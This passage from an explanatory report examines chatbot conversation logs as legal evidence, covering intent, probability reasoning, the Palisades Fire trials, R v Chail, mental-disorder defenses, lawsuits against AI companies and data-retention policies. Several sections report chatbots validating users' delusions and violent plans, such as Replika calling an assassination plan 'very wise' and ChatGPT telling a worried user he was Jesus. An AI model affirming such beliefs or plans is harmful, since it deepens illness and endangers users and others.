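The reader should start with the exact mental state in the charge. Suppose the law requires that Leo meant to damage Grant's maple or knew he was running a serious risk of damaging it. Being sick of Grant doesn't meet either requirement. Asking how much poison a two-foot trunk needs comes close to showing that Leo meant to damage the maple, if he was asking about Grant's trunk.

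It helps to write down innocent explanations before reading further, because they are harder to think of once the log looks damning. Leo might have a dying tree of his own, or he might be writing a detective story. An explanation that would fit any log is of little use, so a useful one predicts something police can check. If Leo does have a dying tree, it should be in his yard, and he has probably complained about it before.

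The reader of a log then has to date each message relative to the act. Leo asked about the dose in August and the tree died in October, which fits a slow poison applied at the end of September. The reader also has to consider what the user knew when he wrote the message. If Leo had asked about tree poison the day after an expert found some in the trunk, he might have asked only because Grant had told him the news.

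Specific details deserve weight when they fit this crime and few others. Few people who are sick of a neighbor have a reason to mention a tree trunk two feet across and a week when the neighbor is away. But people also invent details, as Valle did in his blueprint, so investigators then need to look for evidence of steps taken outside the log, such as a receipt for poison or drill holes in the bark. Finding none counts in Leo's favor if police looked where a purchase would have left a trace.

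Finally, someone has to read the whole log, including the chatbot's replies and the entries from the months before the tree became a problem. Leo may have asked in March how to save the same maple from a fungus. Lawyers and jurors usually start from excerpts chosen by someone who already had an opinion about what the log means.

### Questions asked before and after a death

In February 2026, police in Seoul accused a woman of murdering two men by giving them drinks that contained sedatives. Prosecutors later named her as Kim So-young. Police alleged that she had asked ChatGPT what happens if someone takes sleeping pills with alcohol, how much would be dangerous, and whether it could kill a person. She reportedly admitted putting drugs in the drinks but denied knowing that the men would die.

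The alleged questions bear directly on that denial. Under Korean law, a killing can be murder even if the killer didn't want the victim to die, as long as she foresaw death as a possible result and accepted it. But someone with a prescription for sedatives might ask the same questions for her own safety, so they are weak evidence of intent without the evidence about the drinks. The timing of the questions also matters. If she asked before the first man died, the answers could have warned her before both deaths. If she asked between the deaths, she may have been trying to understand the first, but she would have had the warning before the second.

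The Florida case against Hisham Abugharbieh includes questions he allegedly asked ChatGPT before and after the event, according to a prosecutors' affidavit that Levenson describes. On April 13, 2026, days before his roommate and another student disappeared, Abugharbieh allegedly asked what happens if someone puts a human in a black garbage bag and throws it in a dumpster. ChatGPT answered that this sounded dangerous. He then asked, "How would they find out." Officials later found the body of one of the students, Zamil Limon, in a garbage bag.

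The follow-up is worse for him than the opening question. A curious person might wonder about the bag, but the word "they" suggests he was imagining someone trying to hide a body from the authorities. For an innocent explanation to hold, the date and the method would also have to be coincidences.

On April 19, after the students had vanished, he allegedly asked, "Will my neighbors hear my gun." If he had asked that on April 13, it would have looked like planning. By April 19 it could show planning only if one of the students was still alive, so prosecutors would need to know when each student died. On April 23 he allegedly asked what "missing endangered adult" means. Police use phrases like this in public notices, so a worried roommate might well look it up.

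In Tennessee, prosecutors charged Darron Lee, a former NFL linebacker, with murdering his girlfriend in February 2026. They allege that he described her injuries to ChatGPT and asked what to do before he called 911. A man who had killed her on purpose might do this, but so might one who had hurt her without meaning to kill her or had found her injured and panicked. The messages are more useful for checking his story. If he gave ChatGPT and the police conflicting accounts, at least one is false. But like Ryan Schaefer's questions about the damaged cars, the messages reveal little about what Lee intended beforehand.

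Levenson also mentions a 2024 murder trial in Virginia in which a conversation with Snapchat's AI was key evidence, but doesn't say when the conversation took place. It could have been a plan made before the killing or a confession made after it, which would prove different things.

### How far one question should move the odds

A *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. An analyst multiplies the odds that the claim is true, based on the other evidence, by this ratio to get the updated odds. The numbers in the example below are invented.

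Suppose that before anyone reads a man's chat log, the odds that he poisoned his business partner are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The log shows that he asked how long a certain poison stays in the body. If a guilty person would type that question with probability 0.10 and an innocent person with probability 0.02, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 divided by 0.02, or 5. Multiplying the prior odds by 5 gives odds of 5 to 4, so the probability of guilt rises to 5/9, or about 56%.

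The question is useful evidence because innocent people ask it even less often than poisoners do, although nine out of ten poisoners in this example never ask it. It is still far from proof, since a 56% probability leaves a great deal of reasonable doubt.

Now suppose he asked only after detectives had questioned him about the poisoning. An innocent man under suspicion has a reason to look up the poison, so he might type the question with probability 0.08. The ratio falls to 1.25, and the same question raises the probability of guilt from 20% to only about 24%.

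The inference usually depends most on how likely an innocent person would be to make the same queries, which is also the hardest probability to estimate. It should be estimated for innocent people in the suspect's position, not for the general public. A company could in principle count how many of its users ask about a poison, but it couldn't tell from that count how many would ask after a visit from detectives. Investigators often skip this comparison. At the first Palisades trial, an agent found it suspicious that Rinderknecht had repeatedly searched Google for information about the fire just after it broke out. His lawyer, Steven Haney, pointed out that many people were doing the same, as Luciano-Adams reported. The agent answered that he was going by the timing and number of searches, which could be a fair reply only if he knew how often other people in Los Angeles were searching that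 week.

Analysts can also go wrong by counting one fact many times, because messages in a log are seldom independent. A man who is miserable about a breakup may write fifty messages about it, and once the reader knows that he is miserable, the fiftieth adds almost no information. If an analyst treated ten messages as independent and gave each a likelihood ratio of 5, they would multiply the odds by almost ten million.

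Courts have good reasons to keep this kind of arithmetic away from juries. In *People v. Collins* (1968), a California prosecutor made up probabilities for features of a robber and her companion, such as a blond ponytail and a partly yellow car. He multiplied them as though they were independent to get a 1 in 12 million chance that another couple would match. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The method is safer as a private check, because the analyst has to state how often an innocent person would have typed the same thing.

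### Why a large log nearly always contains something alarming

Investigators often read everything and pick out whatever looks worst. In the poison example, by contrast, they had one question in mind and checked whether the suspect had asked it.

Suppose that one in every 5,000 messages an innocent person writes happens to look incriminating. In a log of 10,000 messages, two would look incriminating on average. If messages are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (4,999/5,000)^10,000, or about 86%.

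Finding such a message is therefore very weak evidence of guilt. If 95% of guilty people's logs contained one, the likelihood ratio would be 0.95 divided by 0.86, or about 1.1, which would raise a 20% probability of guilt to about 22%.

Alarming messages tend to cluster. A person who writes one grim thing on a bad night may write six, and then nothing like it for a year. This lowers the chance that an innocent log contains any alarming messages, but an innocent log with one may well contain several, so finding six is weaker evidence of intent than it seems.

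The best remedy is for investigators to decide what to look for before they read the log. If they limit themselves to the 20 messages nearest in time to the crime, the chance that at least one looks incriminating by accident is only about 0.4%. They can search the rest for context, but should tell the court how much they read and how they chose what to quote.

### What Rinderknecht typed

At the invented rate of one alarming message per 5,000 interactions, an innocent log of 8,000 interactions, the length of Rinderknecht's, would contain at least one alarming message about 80% of the time, but prosecutors had many more than one.

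The best known is the image prompt of July 11, 2024, almost six months before the fire. In it, Rinderknecht asked for "a dystopian painting divided in to distinct parts," as the AI Incident Database quotes it, including a burning forest. In another prompt, he asked for a tsunami and burning trees, with people "screaming and suffering and drowning." Luciano-Adams reported an agent's testimony that Rinderknecht had ChatGPT generate dozens of related images of rich people dining in an advanced city and ignoring or enjoying the misery around them.

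Prosecutors described some of the results as pictures of a burning city, but the chatbot may have added the city. Futurism's *Suspect Fantasized About Arson on ChatGPT Before Setting Deadly Fire* points out that the prompts then public seemed to ask only for a burning forest. Bloomberg Law later wrote that Rinderknecht had asked for a city in flames and floods, although the prompt it quotes mentions trees and water. An analyst tracing who first raised each idea should attribute the burning forest to Rinderknecht and leave the burning city undecided until they have seen every prompt.

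He argued with ChatGPT when it refused his requests. When it told him that a scene contained too much suffering, he answered, "That's the reality." He also told it to stick to what it had said at first. His persistence is good evidence that he wanted the picture, but much weaker evidence that he wanted a fire. His answer suggests that he thought he was depicting the world as it already was.

About a month before the fire, the defendant told ChatGPT that he had burned a Bible and felt liberated. At another point he asked, "Why am I so angry all the time?" and wrote that loneliness and the cost of living made him anxious. On New Year's Eve he vented to the chatbot while sending angry messages to a woman he had been involved with, according to testimony reported in iNFOnews' *Prosecutors paint Palisades Fire suspect as a premeditated arsonist in opening statements*.

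Rinderknecht also typed things well after the fire that look bad. He asked about clearing an iCloud account about a week after agents interviewed him and seized his devices. The lead agent, Michael Montevidoni, testified that in the summer of 2025 Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT for the address of DoorDash's chief executive and said he was going to kill the executive.

| When | What he typed | Reading that hurts him | Innocent reading |
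|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Request for a painting with a burning forest | Fascination with fire and anger at the rich | Political art about inequality and the climate |
| About a month before | He burned a Bible and felt liberated | He enjoyed setting things alight | He was angry at religion |
| New Year's Eve | Anger about a woman | A motive for lashing out | Loneliness on a holiday |
| During the 911 call | Question about fault and cigarettes | He was staging an excuse, or had dropped a cigarette | A smoker near a fire feared blame |
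| About a week after the interview | Question about clearing an iCloud account | He was destroying evidence | He had private files |
| Summer 2025 | Request for an executive's address, with a threat | Violent hostility toward the rich | He was venting about a different target, months later |

The jury had to decide whether he had started the fire before it could consider whether he had acted "maliciously." None of the messages in the table mentions a plan to burn that or any other hillside. At most, they show that he had a grievance and an interest in fire, which makes it somewhat more likely that he would set one.

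The cigarette question deserves the most weight because it came within minutes of the fire and was about its cause. But many other smokers near a fire on a dry hillside would worry about the same thing. ABC7's *Closing arguments expected in arson trial of Palisades Fire suspect* mentions that Rinderknecht smoked. The screen recording is harder to explain innocently, since most people calling 911 don't document the call. Haney told jurors that poor reception had kept several earlier calls from connecting. A man who had failed to get through might record the next attempt to prove he had tried.

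The threat against the executive is the most frightening message and one of the least useful for inferring intent. Although specific, it came months after the fire and was about a shooting or stabbing, if it was about anything real. A jury could easily take it as proof that he was dangerous, and the rule against character evidence exists to prevent that inference.

### Why jurors saw the prompts but not the pictures

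Judge Anne Hwang ruled twice on the ChatGPT images before the first trial. On April 15, 2026, she refused to suppress evidence from the search warrants, including images on Rinderknecht's phone of a burning city. *Palisades Fire Suspect Can't Toss Warrants, ChatGPT Images* (Clough, 2026) reported that she found the government had relied on more than his presence near the scene to get the warrants. On May 20, she barred prosecutors from introducing the images. Haney had called them "very, very prejudicial" and argued that prosecutors were taking them out of context, according to the Associated Press (2026).

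These rulings are consistent because the judge decided in April whether agents had obtained the evidence lawfully, and in May whether a jury should see it.

According to Bloomberg Law, Hwang excluded the images but let prosecutors display the prompts and the transcript of the defendant's arguments with the chatbot. This explains why jurors heard a good deal about the images in June despite the May ruling.

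That was a sensible distinction. Rinderknecht wrote the prompts, but software determined the picture's composition and the amount of fire in it. If ChatGPT added the burning city, jurors would have seen an image of the disaster that he had never requested, and it would have been hard to forget in a trial about a burned neighborhood. The prompts were prejudicial too, but jurors could at least see which words were his.

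Hwang's instruction that the ChatGPT records could bear on motive but not on the central arson claims is more puzzling. Motive mattered mainly because it made it more likely that Rinderknecht had lit the fire, which was the central claim. She probably meant that anger alone couldn't prove arson. But a juror who took her literally would have had little use for the messages until other evidence had convinced him that Rinderknecht started the fire.

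### The first trial

The original indictment charged Rinderknecht with one count each of destroying property by fire, arson of property used in interstate commerce and setting timber afire, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Jonathan Rinderknecht* (2026). Hannah's *A vengeful arsonist or a convenient scapegoat?* reports that prosecutors called more than thirty witnesses over six days. They argued that Rinderknecht wanted revenge on society and had set the fire with a barbecue lighter.

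The prosecutors' best evidence came from outside the log. Cameras showed Rinderknecht's car driving toward the trailhead, and his phone was at the clearing where investigators thought the fire began. He had told them that he was alone there and had neither seen nor heard fireworks, which hurt his defense because fireworks were Haney's main alternative explanation. Videos he took shortly before midnight also showed no fireworks.

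Each of these points had a weakness. An analyst said that Rinderknecht's phone was the only one that consistently appeared in the immediate area, but Verizon no longer had its records when investigators asked for them, and some hikers may not have carried phones. Agents found a lighter in his glove compartment, where a smoker might keep one. His videos covered the minutes before midnight, but people often set off fireworks at midnight itself. Claims Journal (2026) reports that he also called 911 more than a dozen times, which is odd behavior for someone who wants a fire to spread. Montevidoni answered that some arsonists call for help because they enjoy the rush. That may be true of some arsonists, but it makes the calls useless as evidence either way.

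Testimony from passengers supported part of the log. Two of the defendant's Uber passengers described him as enraged, and another remembered him praising Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing a health insurance executive. His anger therefore also appeared outside his chatbot conversations. But a student he drove on the night of the fire remembered him as quiet and normal, and none of the passengers' accounts shows what he did on the hill.

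Haney asked Montevidoni whether he believed that Rinderknecht had wanted to burn down rich people's houses. "I can't speak to the intentions of the defendant," the agent replied. He may just have been staying within his role, because federal rules generally stop even an expert from telling a jury whether a defendant had the mental state that the crime requires. His answer therefore doesn't necessarily undermine the government's theory, even though he had gone through all 8,000 interactions.

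On June 26 Hwang declared a mistrial. KEYT reported that jurors had split 10 to 2 in favor of acquittal, and that a juror who voted not guilty thought there wasn't enough proof. The juror's explanation fits a common weakness of motive evidence, since a person can believe all the evidence of Rinderknecht's anger and still not know how the fire started.

### The retrial

In August, prosecutors obtained a revised indictment that dropped the timber count. One of the two remaining counts concerned damage from the New Year's fire, and the other covered the destruction from both fires (Abel, 2026, *Rinderknecht retrial about to begin in Los Angeles*). Prosecutors also wanted Hwang to tell jurors not to consider whether firefighters had put out the first fire properly, because they worried that the subject would cause another deadlock. In late October, Hwang was inclined to agree but put off a final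 decision. Haney planned to present a similar defense, with new attention to tests on the lighter.

Jury selection began on November 2. After about two weeks of testimony, jurors started deliberating on November 18, as *Jury Deliberations Underway in Second Palisades Arson Trial* (2026) reported. On November 20 they convicted Rinderknecht on both counts. Hwang is due to sentence him on March 17, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* (2026).

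It isn't clear which ChatGPT messages the second jury saw. Before the retrial, Abel described a prosecution case that again relied on digital records, so jurors probably saw some of the messages shown at the first trial. But prosecutors could have cut the messages about the defendant's love life or spent more time on the cigarette question, and either choice would have changed the jury's picture of him.

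*Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (Eastman, 2026) reports that jurors in the retrial cited Rinderknecht's own testimony as key evidence. That would be a major difference from the first trial, where ABC7 reported that four defense witnesses testified within roughly an hour. When a defendant testifies, jurors can judge his account directly, and if they find it false, they may treat the lie as a sign of guilt.

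The log may still have mattered, even if the jurors' explanation doesn't reflect it. Once Rinderknecht testified, prosecutors could question him about anything relevant in his messages. If he explained the cigarette question poorly, a juror might later say that his testimony decided the case, even though that question came from the log.

### Why the two outcomes can't isolate the logs' weight

The first jury read the ChatGPT messages and mostly wanted to acquit, and the second jury convicted. This difference doesn't show that the messages were weak evidence or that something else led to the conviction, because too much changed between the trials. The second trial had different jurors, fewer charges, and probably testimony from the defendant that the first jury never heard. There may also have been new evidence about the lighter and a new instruction about the firefighters.

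The messages could have been essential to the conviction even if both juries saw the same ones. Suppose a juror would not have convicted Rinderknecht on the logs alone in either trial, but would have convicted him in the second on the logs and his testimony together. Suppose also that she would have acquitted him both times without the logs. The conviction would then depend on the logs, even though they would not explain why the trials ended differently.

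The prosecution's theory may have changed as well. In late October prosecutors still said the defendant had used a lighter, which is hard to reconcile with the cigarette theory that, according to his lawyer, they presented at the retrial. The messages about inequality are relevant if he lit the fire deliberately to punish the rich, but they hardly matter if he dropped a cigarette. In that case, prosecutors would have needed to show that he willfully disregarded the danger, because carelessness alone isn't malicious.

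A guilty verdict means the jurors found malice proved, but either purpose or willful disregard can satisfy that requirement. The conviction therefore doesn't show that they believed the revenge theory, even though prosecutors spent much of the first trial on it.

Interviews with jurors could help, but people are not very good at identifying what changed their minds, and a dramatic day of testimony is easier to remember than a gradual impression from a transcript. An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could give several hundred mock jurors the same summary of the evidence and randomly decide which of them also see the ChatGPT messages. Some could see only the cigarette question, and others only the messages about anger and inequality. Mock verdicts have no consequences for a defendant, so they might differ from real ones, but the comparison would at least show whether the messages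 change votes, and whether the ones about anger change more votes than the cigarette question.

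## Logs offered to show illness, distress or innocence

Defendants also offer chat logs, usually to show that they were ill. Victims and civil litigants use them to show fear or distress. One of the fullest accounts of how a judge weighed such a log comes from England, where a young man told a chatbot that he meant to kill the Queen.

### *R v Chail*

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and he said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to an offense under the Treason Act 1842, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. There was no trial, so before sentencing him the judge had to decide how ill Chail had been. *R v Chail* (Hilliard, 2023) sets out his AI chats by date, along with evidence from three psychiatrists.

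On December 2, Chail had joined Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and made one called Sarai. They exchanged more than 5,000 messages, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. When he asked whether Sarai still loved him knowing that he was an assassin, it answered, "Absolutely I do." On December 11 Sarai told him that his purpose was to live, but when he wrote on December 17 that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied, "That's very wise." On Christmas Eve he said he would die the next day. Sarai answered that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

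The psychiatrists disagreed about what the log showed. On December 18, Chail told Sarai that it loved him because of its programming, and it replied that it was a robot "through and through." Professor Blackwood, the prosecution's expert, found very little sign of psychosis in the chats and thought Chail knew he was dealing with software. Dr. Hafferty, who had treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought the messages showed him losing contact with reality. Hilliard agreed with Hafferty. Chail had sometimes tested whether Sarai was real, but he hadn't accepted the results and still expected to join it after death.

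Hilliard concluded that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day and had become so in September at the earliest. But Chail had formed the plan earlier that year, when he was not psychotic, and had applied for police and military jobs partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow in November. He did all this before he created the chatbot, Sarai, so it can't have given him the idea.

Hilliard quotes Chail's December 17 message but not Sarai's reply. The omission is reasonable because his view of Chail's responsibility depended mostly on when Chail formed the plan and when he fell ill, and a reply in December could not change either date. Sarai's encouragement may still have strengthened Chail's resolve. Blackwood thought so, and Dr. Brown, another Broadmoor psychiatrist, thought Chail's loneliness and depression had made him especially vulnerable to it.

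The log also supported a statement Chail made in his own favor. He told police he gave himself up because he remembered Sarai telling him his purpose was to live. The December 11 message shows that Sarai wrote this, but not that Chail was thinking of it at the castle. Hilliard accepted the explanation. Chail also kept a journal, but many of its entries had no clear date, and he wrote in it that he would "remove the parts of me lying." The timestamped chats were a better record of what he thought and when.

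Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years in custody and five more on licence, the British term for supervised release. He took about a sixth off each sentence for mental disorder before making other reductions. Under a "hybrid order," Chail would stay in hospital until he was well enough to go to prison.

### Insanity and diminished responsibility

Chail's illness affected only his sentence. A log can also be relevant to English law's two main defenses based on mental disorder.

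The test for insanity comes from *M'Naghten's Case* (1843). The defendant has to show that a disease of the mind left him unable to reason properly, so that he didn't know what he was doing or didn't know it was wrong. A man who thinks he is slicing bread when he is stabbing his brother, for example, doesn't know what he is doing. English courts reject the second ground if the defendant knew that the act was illegal or that ordinary people would condemn it. If the defense succeeds, the verdict is not guilty by reason of insanity.

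A person can be severely psychotic and still fail this test. In *Rex v Carla Lovejoy* (Central Criminal Court, 2026), all three psychiatrists agreed that a mother's psychosis had driven her to stab her disabled daughter, who survived. A police camera recorded the mother saying "I've done a terrible thing" and "I had no choice." The jury was sure she had known the attack was wrong and convicted her of attempted murder. The judge sent her to hospital with no time limit. Her remark about having no choice fits her illness, but a person can feel compelled to do something she knows is wrong.

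Diminished responsibility is a defense only to murder, and it reduces the crime to manslaughter. The defendant needs a recognized medical condition that substantially impaired his ability to understand his conduct, make a rational judgment or control himself. The condition must also help explain the killing. He can use this defense even if he knew that killing was wrong. In *R v Mouhamadou Fall* (Crown Court at Manchester, 2026), a jury rejected insanity but accepted diminished responsibility for a man with undiagnosed schizophrenia who had killed his father and a passing cyclist. The judge must then grade the defendant's retained responsibility as high, medium or lower (*R v Alfie Turner*). A log can therefore affect the sentence even if both sides agree that he was ill.

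Being persuaded by a chatbot is not a medical condition, so neither defense can depend on that alone. The psychiatrists in *R v James Madden* (2026) faced a similar problem with cannabis. One said the drug had intensified the defendant's psychosis, but because the psychosis continued for months after he stopped using it, they diagnosed a lasting disorder rather than a temporary effect of the drug. Delusions that persist long after a defendant loses access to a chatbot would support the same conclusion. If they fade after his arrest, the reason is harder to identify, because he may have started treatment at about the time he lost his phone.

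American tests for insanity vary. Federal law requires a severe mental disease that left the defendant unable to appreciate what he was doing or that it was wrong. Maine's test is whether he lacked "substantial capacity" to appreciate the wrongfulness of his conduct. A few states have abolished insanity as a separate defense.

### Defendants whose illness involved a chatbot

In October 2025, a Maine judge found Samuel Whittemore not criminally responsible for killing his wife, Margaux, and attacking his mother. A state forensic psychologist testified that Whittemore was bipolar and had been manic and delusional at the time (Bangor Daily News, 2025). She said he had been talking to ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day, and that this and stress at work had helped make him unstable. A defense expert testified that Whittemore believed robots were taking over the world and that his wife had become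 part machine.

Whittemore's defense succeeded because experts, including the state's own psychologist, diagnosed a serious illness. The 14-hour figure came from Whittemore himself. A log could have confirmed it and shown whether he or ChatGPT first brought up people turning into machines. By his account, the chatbot flattered him by saying he was smart and special, which is very different from telling him that his wife was a robot.

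A chatbot's encouragement helps a defendant much less without a finding of insanity. Brett Dadig, a Pittsburgh man, stalked and threatened 11 women in 2025. The government itself drew attention to the chatbot's influence in charging documents, which described ChatGPT as his "therapist" and "best friend" and said that it had encouraged him, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1506*. He pleaded guilty in March 2026, and a judge sentenced him to years in prison that October, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

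### Reading a log as a clinician

An expert reading a log for signs of illness can start by working out when the illness began. The log may be the only detailed record of those weeks, because many of these people have never seen a psychiatrist. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical center involved people in their first episode of psychosis. The expert should compare the user's messages with his own earlier ones. A change to writing through the night and almost entirely about one new subject is more informative than one strange sentence.

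Much of the evidence for a diagnosis can come from outside the log. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no history of mental illness who began using ChatGPT heavily while working on his master's thesis. Over eight weeks, he came to believe that he could predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs, and ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. A reader could date each step from the chats, but it took a medical assessment to establish that he had no physical illness or history of drug use. Østergaard thinks the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. That is plausible, but someone becoming manic may also sleep less and type more, so heavy use could be partly a symptom.

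The expert must also judge whether a belief was fixed. A delusion is a false belief that someone keeps despite strong evidence against it, so the most useful exchanges are those that challenge the belief. Since chatbots often reinforce delusions, a log may contain hardly any challenges, and then the expert needs to know how the user responded when family or friends disagreed. The user's actions matter too. Østergaard's patient contacted several politicians about his ideas, which suggests he wasn't writing fiction.

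It is harder to tell from a log whether a defendant knew that the act was wrong. A message such as "I know I'd go to prison for this" is strong evidence against insanity. Secrecy is weaker evidence. Chail told his family that he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines, which suggests he knew they would try to stop him, but a deluded person may also hide a plan from people he thinks are conspiring against him. The legal test is what the defendant knew during the act, and psychosis can fluctuate, so a lucid message on Monday doesn't prove that he was lucid on Thursday.

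Diagnosing someone from text alone is risky. Prayer, sarcasm and role-play can all look like delusion, and the strangest phrases may have come from the chatbot. Early symptoms are also a poor predictor of later illness, even for clinicians who meet the patient. In the clinical model of psychosis that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues adapted for their simulations, people with severe early symptoms had only a 28% risk of developing the illness. According to Rainforest Journalism Fund, OpenAI has estimated that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users show "possible signs" of psychosis or mania, which is not the same as a diagnosis, and has said that such estimates may change significantly.

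A report can also sound clinical without having any medical basis. In a lawsuit, a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports portraying her as psychologically defective and dangerous, and that he sent them to her family, colleagues and clients (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026).

Ethics guidelines for American forensic psychiatrists allow an opinion without a personal examination if an examination isn't feasible, but the expert has to say that there was none and explain how this limits the opinion. An expert who has only read a log has less to go on than one who has interviewed the defendant, and even an interview can carry less weight than longer contact. In Chail's case, Hilliard gave more weight on the question of autism to the doctors who had treated Chail for months than to Blackwood,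 who had interviewed him for about four hours.

### A victim's questions to ChatGPT

Aurora Tila was 13 when her former boyfriend killed her in Piacenza, in northern Italy. She had asked ChatGPT what a toxic relationship was and whether she should leave him. The court treated her questions as proof that he had been stalking her, according to Italian news reports from March 2026 listed in the OECD's *ChatGPT Conversations Used as Evidence in Aurora Tila Stalking and Murder Case*.

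Aurora's state of mind mattered because Italian law defines stalking as repeated threats or harassment that cause the victim lasting anxiety, make her reasonably fear for someone's safety, or force her to change her habits. Aurora could not testify about this, but her questions showed that she was distressed before anyone had a reason to build a case.

The questions are weaker evidence of what the boy did. Many teenagers ask about toxic relationships without being stalked, so a court also needs messages from him or witnesses to his behavior. According to the AI-generated summary on the OECD page, ChatGPT's outputs documented her distress. But the Italian headlines refer mostly to her questions, which are much better evidence because she wrote them.

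### Lawsuits against chatbot companies

In a wrongful-death suit against an AI company, the family offers the log as evidence of both the user's condition and the product's behavior. The best-known example is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Adam Raine's parents filed in California in August 2025. Adam had died by suicide that April, at 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

Adam's parents say in their complaint that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. It also said that he had broken its terms of use. The 404 Media article *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says* summed up that response as blaming the user.

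Both sides can find support in the same log. Evidence that Adam was already suicidal helps OpenAI argue that its product didn't cause his death. It may also help his parents, because a company has more reason to protect someone whose messages show he is at risk. The number of times the chatbot mentioned suicide doesn't show how many of those messages encouraged Adam and how many urged him to call a crisis line. The flags are good evidence that OpenAI's software detected a danger, but not that any employee read the messages.

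The expert in such a case can't examine the person who died, so she has to reconstruct his mental state from the log, his medical records and interviews with people who knew him. This method is called a psychological autopsy. His family may be a better source on his mood at dinner than the log, but they may not have known what he was telling the chatbot at night.

In a suit over the death of an Alabama woman, the family's side alleges that ChatGPT fed her religious delusions. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) takes its title from ChatGPT's alleged replies. Such a reply is important evidence about the product because it dismisses the possibility that the user is ill.

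Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt, sued OpenAI in July 2026 over his conversations with ChatGPT. According to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026), he had told ChatGPT he was worried that he was delusional, and it still insisted he was Jesus. His lawyers can argue that this message was a clear warning, while OpenAI can argue that he still had enough insight to stop. The first argument seems stronger, since people losing touch with reality often have moments of doubt, and he asked for help during one of his.

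### How evidence of distress can backfire

A defendant who offers a log to show that he was ill may also show the jury how carefully he planned the crime. Lindsay Clancy, a Massachusetts woman, killed her three children, and a single juror blocked her acquittal. Associated Press' *Holdout juror in the Lindsay Clancy trial* (2026) reports that the juror was influenced by how "methodical" he thought she had been. Her case didn't involve a chatbot, but practical questions that a defendant asked a chatbot could affect jurors in the same way. People can plan methodically because of a delusion, so an expert would need to explain why careful planning doesn't rule out psychosis.

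The hearsay rule also limits how a defendant can use his own messages. In American courts, an expert may rely on messages that the jury can't otherwise see, but prosecutors can then question her about the parts of the log she left out. A defendant who wins may still not go free. Whittemore must stay in a psychiatric hospital until he is no longer dangerous, and violent messages could make it harder to persuade a judge that he has recovered.

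In civil cases, people who sue over emotional harm make their own mental state an issue, so defendants can look for other causes of the harm. A boy known in court filings as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, alleging that their apps had addicted him and damaged his mental health. The companies denied this, and their lawyers put his ChatGPT conversations into the public record, as Waldvogel and De Vynck reported.

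In October 2024, when he was 14, he told ChatGPT that his father expected him to get a million-dollar settlement. His father had said something like "if the money doesn't make you happy, I don't know what will," and the boy asked what his father meant. A defense lawyer could use the exchange to suggest that the family was suing for money, or that the boy's unhappiness had more to do with his father than with TikTok. The exchange is poor evidence of the family's motive, because the boy was repeating someone else's words and didn't understand them. The argument about his unhappiness is a fairer use of his chats, but a teenager can have trouble at home and also be harmed by an app.

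By late July 2026, R.K.C. had settled with three of the companies and dropped his case against Meta. His lawyers said they were concerned about putting him through a "grueling weeks-long trial." One of them, Mike Morgan, said the logs had "no bearing" on how the case ended. He may be right, but a 15-year-old facing that trial would have known that the companies' lawyers could read his messages aloud.

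## How long AI companies keep conversations and what they promise users

The companies that R.K.C. sued could use a conversation from October 2024 because a copy still existed when their lawyers looked for it. Whether a copy survives usually depends on what the user has deleted and on the chatbot company's retention rules, which vary widely and have many exceptions.

### What the companies keep

OpenAI keeps an ordinary ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it. The conversation then disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules its own copy for deletion within 30 days, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describes a similar policy for Claude. Google deletes Gemini conversations after 18 months unless the user chooses another period, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Meta tells people how to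 delete their conversations with Meta AI but doesn't say when it will delete its own copy.

The dates in the table show when each statement was current, and a dash means the company's consumer pages give no rule. The API is the connection other businesses use to build a model into their own software.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) | Meta (Meta AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
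| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them (Nov. 2026) | No fixed limit; the user can delete them (July 2026) | 18 months; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit (Mar. 2026) | No stated period (Nov. 2026) |
| After deletion | Up to 30 days (Nov. 2026) | Up to 30 days (July 2026) | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed the chat (Mar. 2026) | No stated period (Nov. 2026) |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days (Nov. 2026) | 30 days (Nov. 2026) | 72 hours (May 2026) | Not saved in Incognito Chat (May 2026) |
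| Training data | De-identified copies may outlast deletion; no stated period (Nov. 2026) | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training (July 2026) | Up to 3 years for reviewed chats (May 2026) | Meta uses chats to improve its AI; no stated period (Nov. 2026) |
| Safety-flagged chats | May outlast deletion if OpenAI bans the account; no stated period (2026) | Up to 2 years, and safety scores up to 7 (July 2026) | Longer if necessary to prevent abuse (Mar. 2026) | — |
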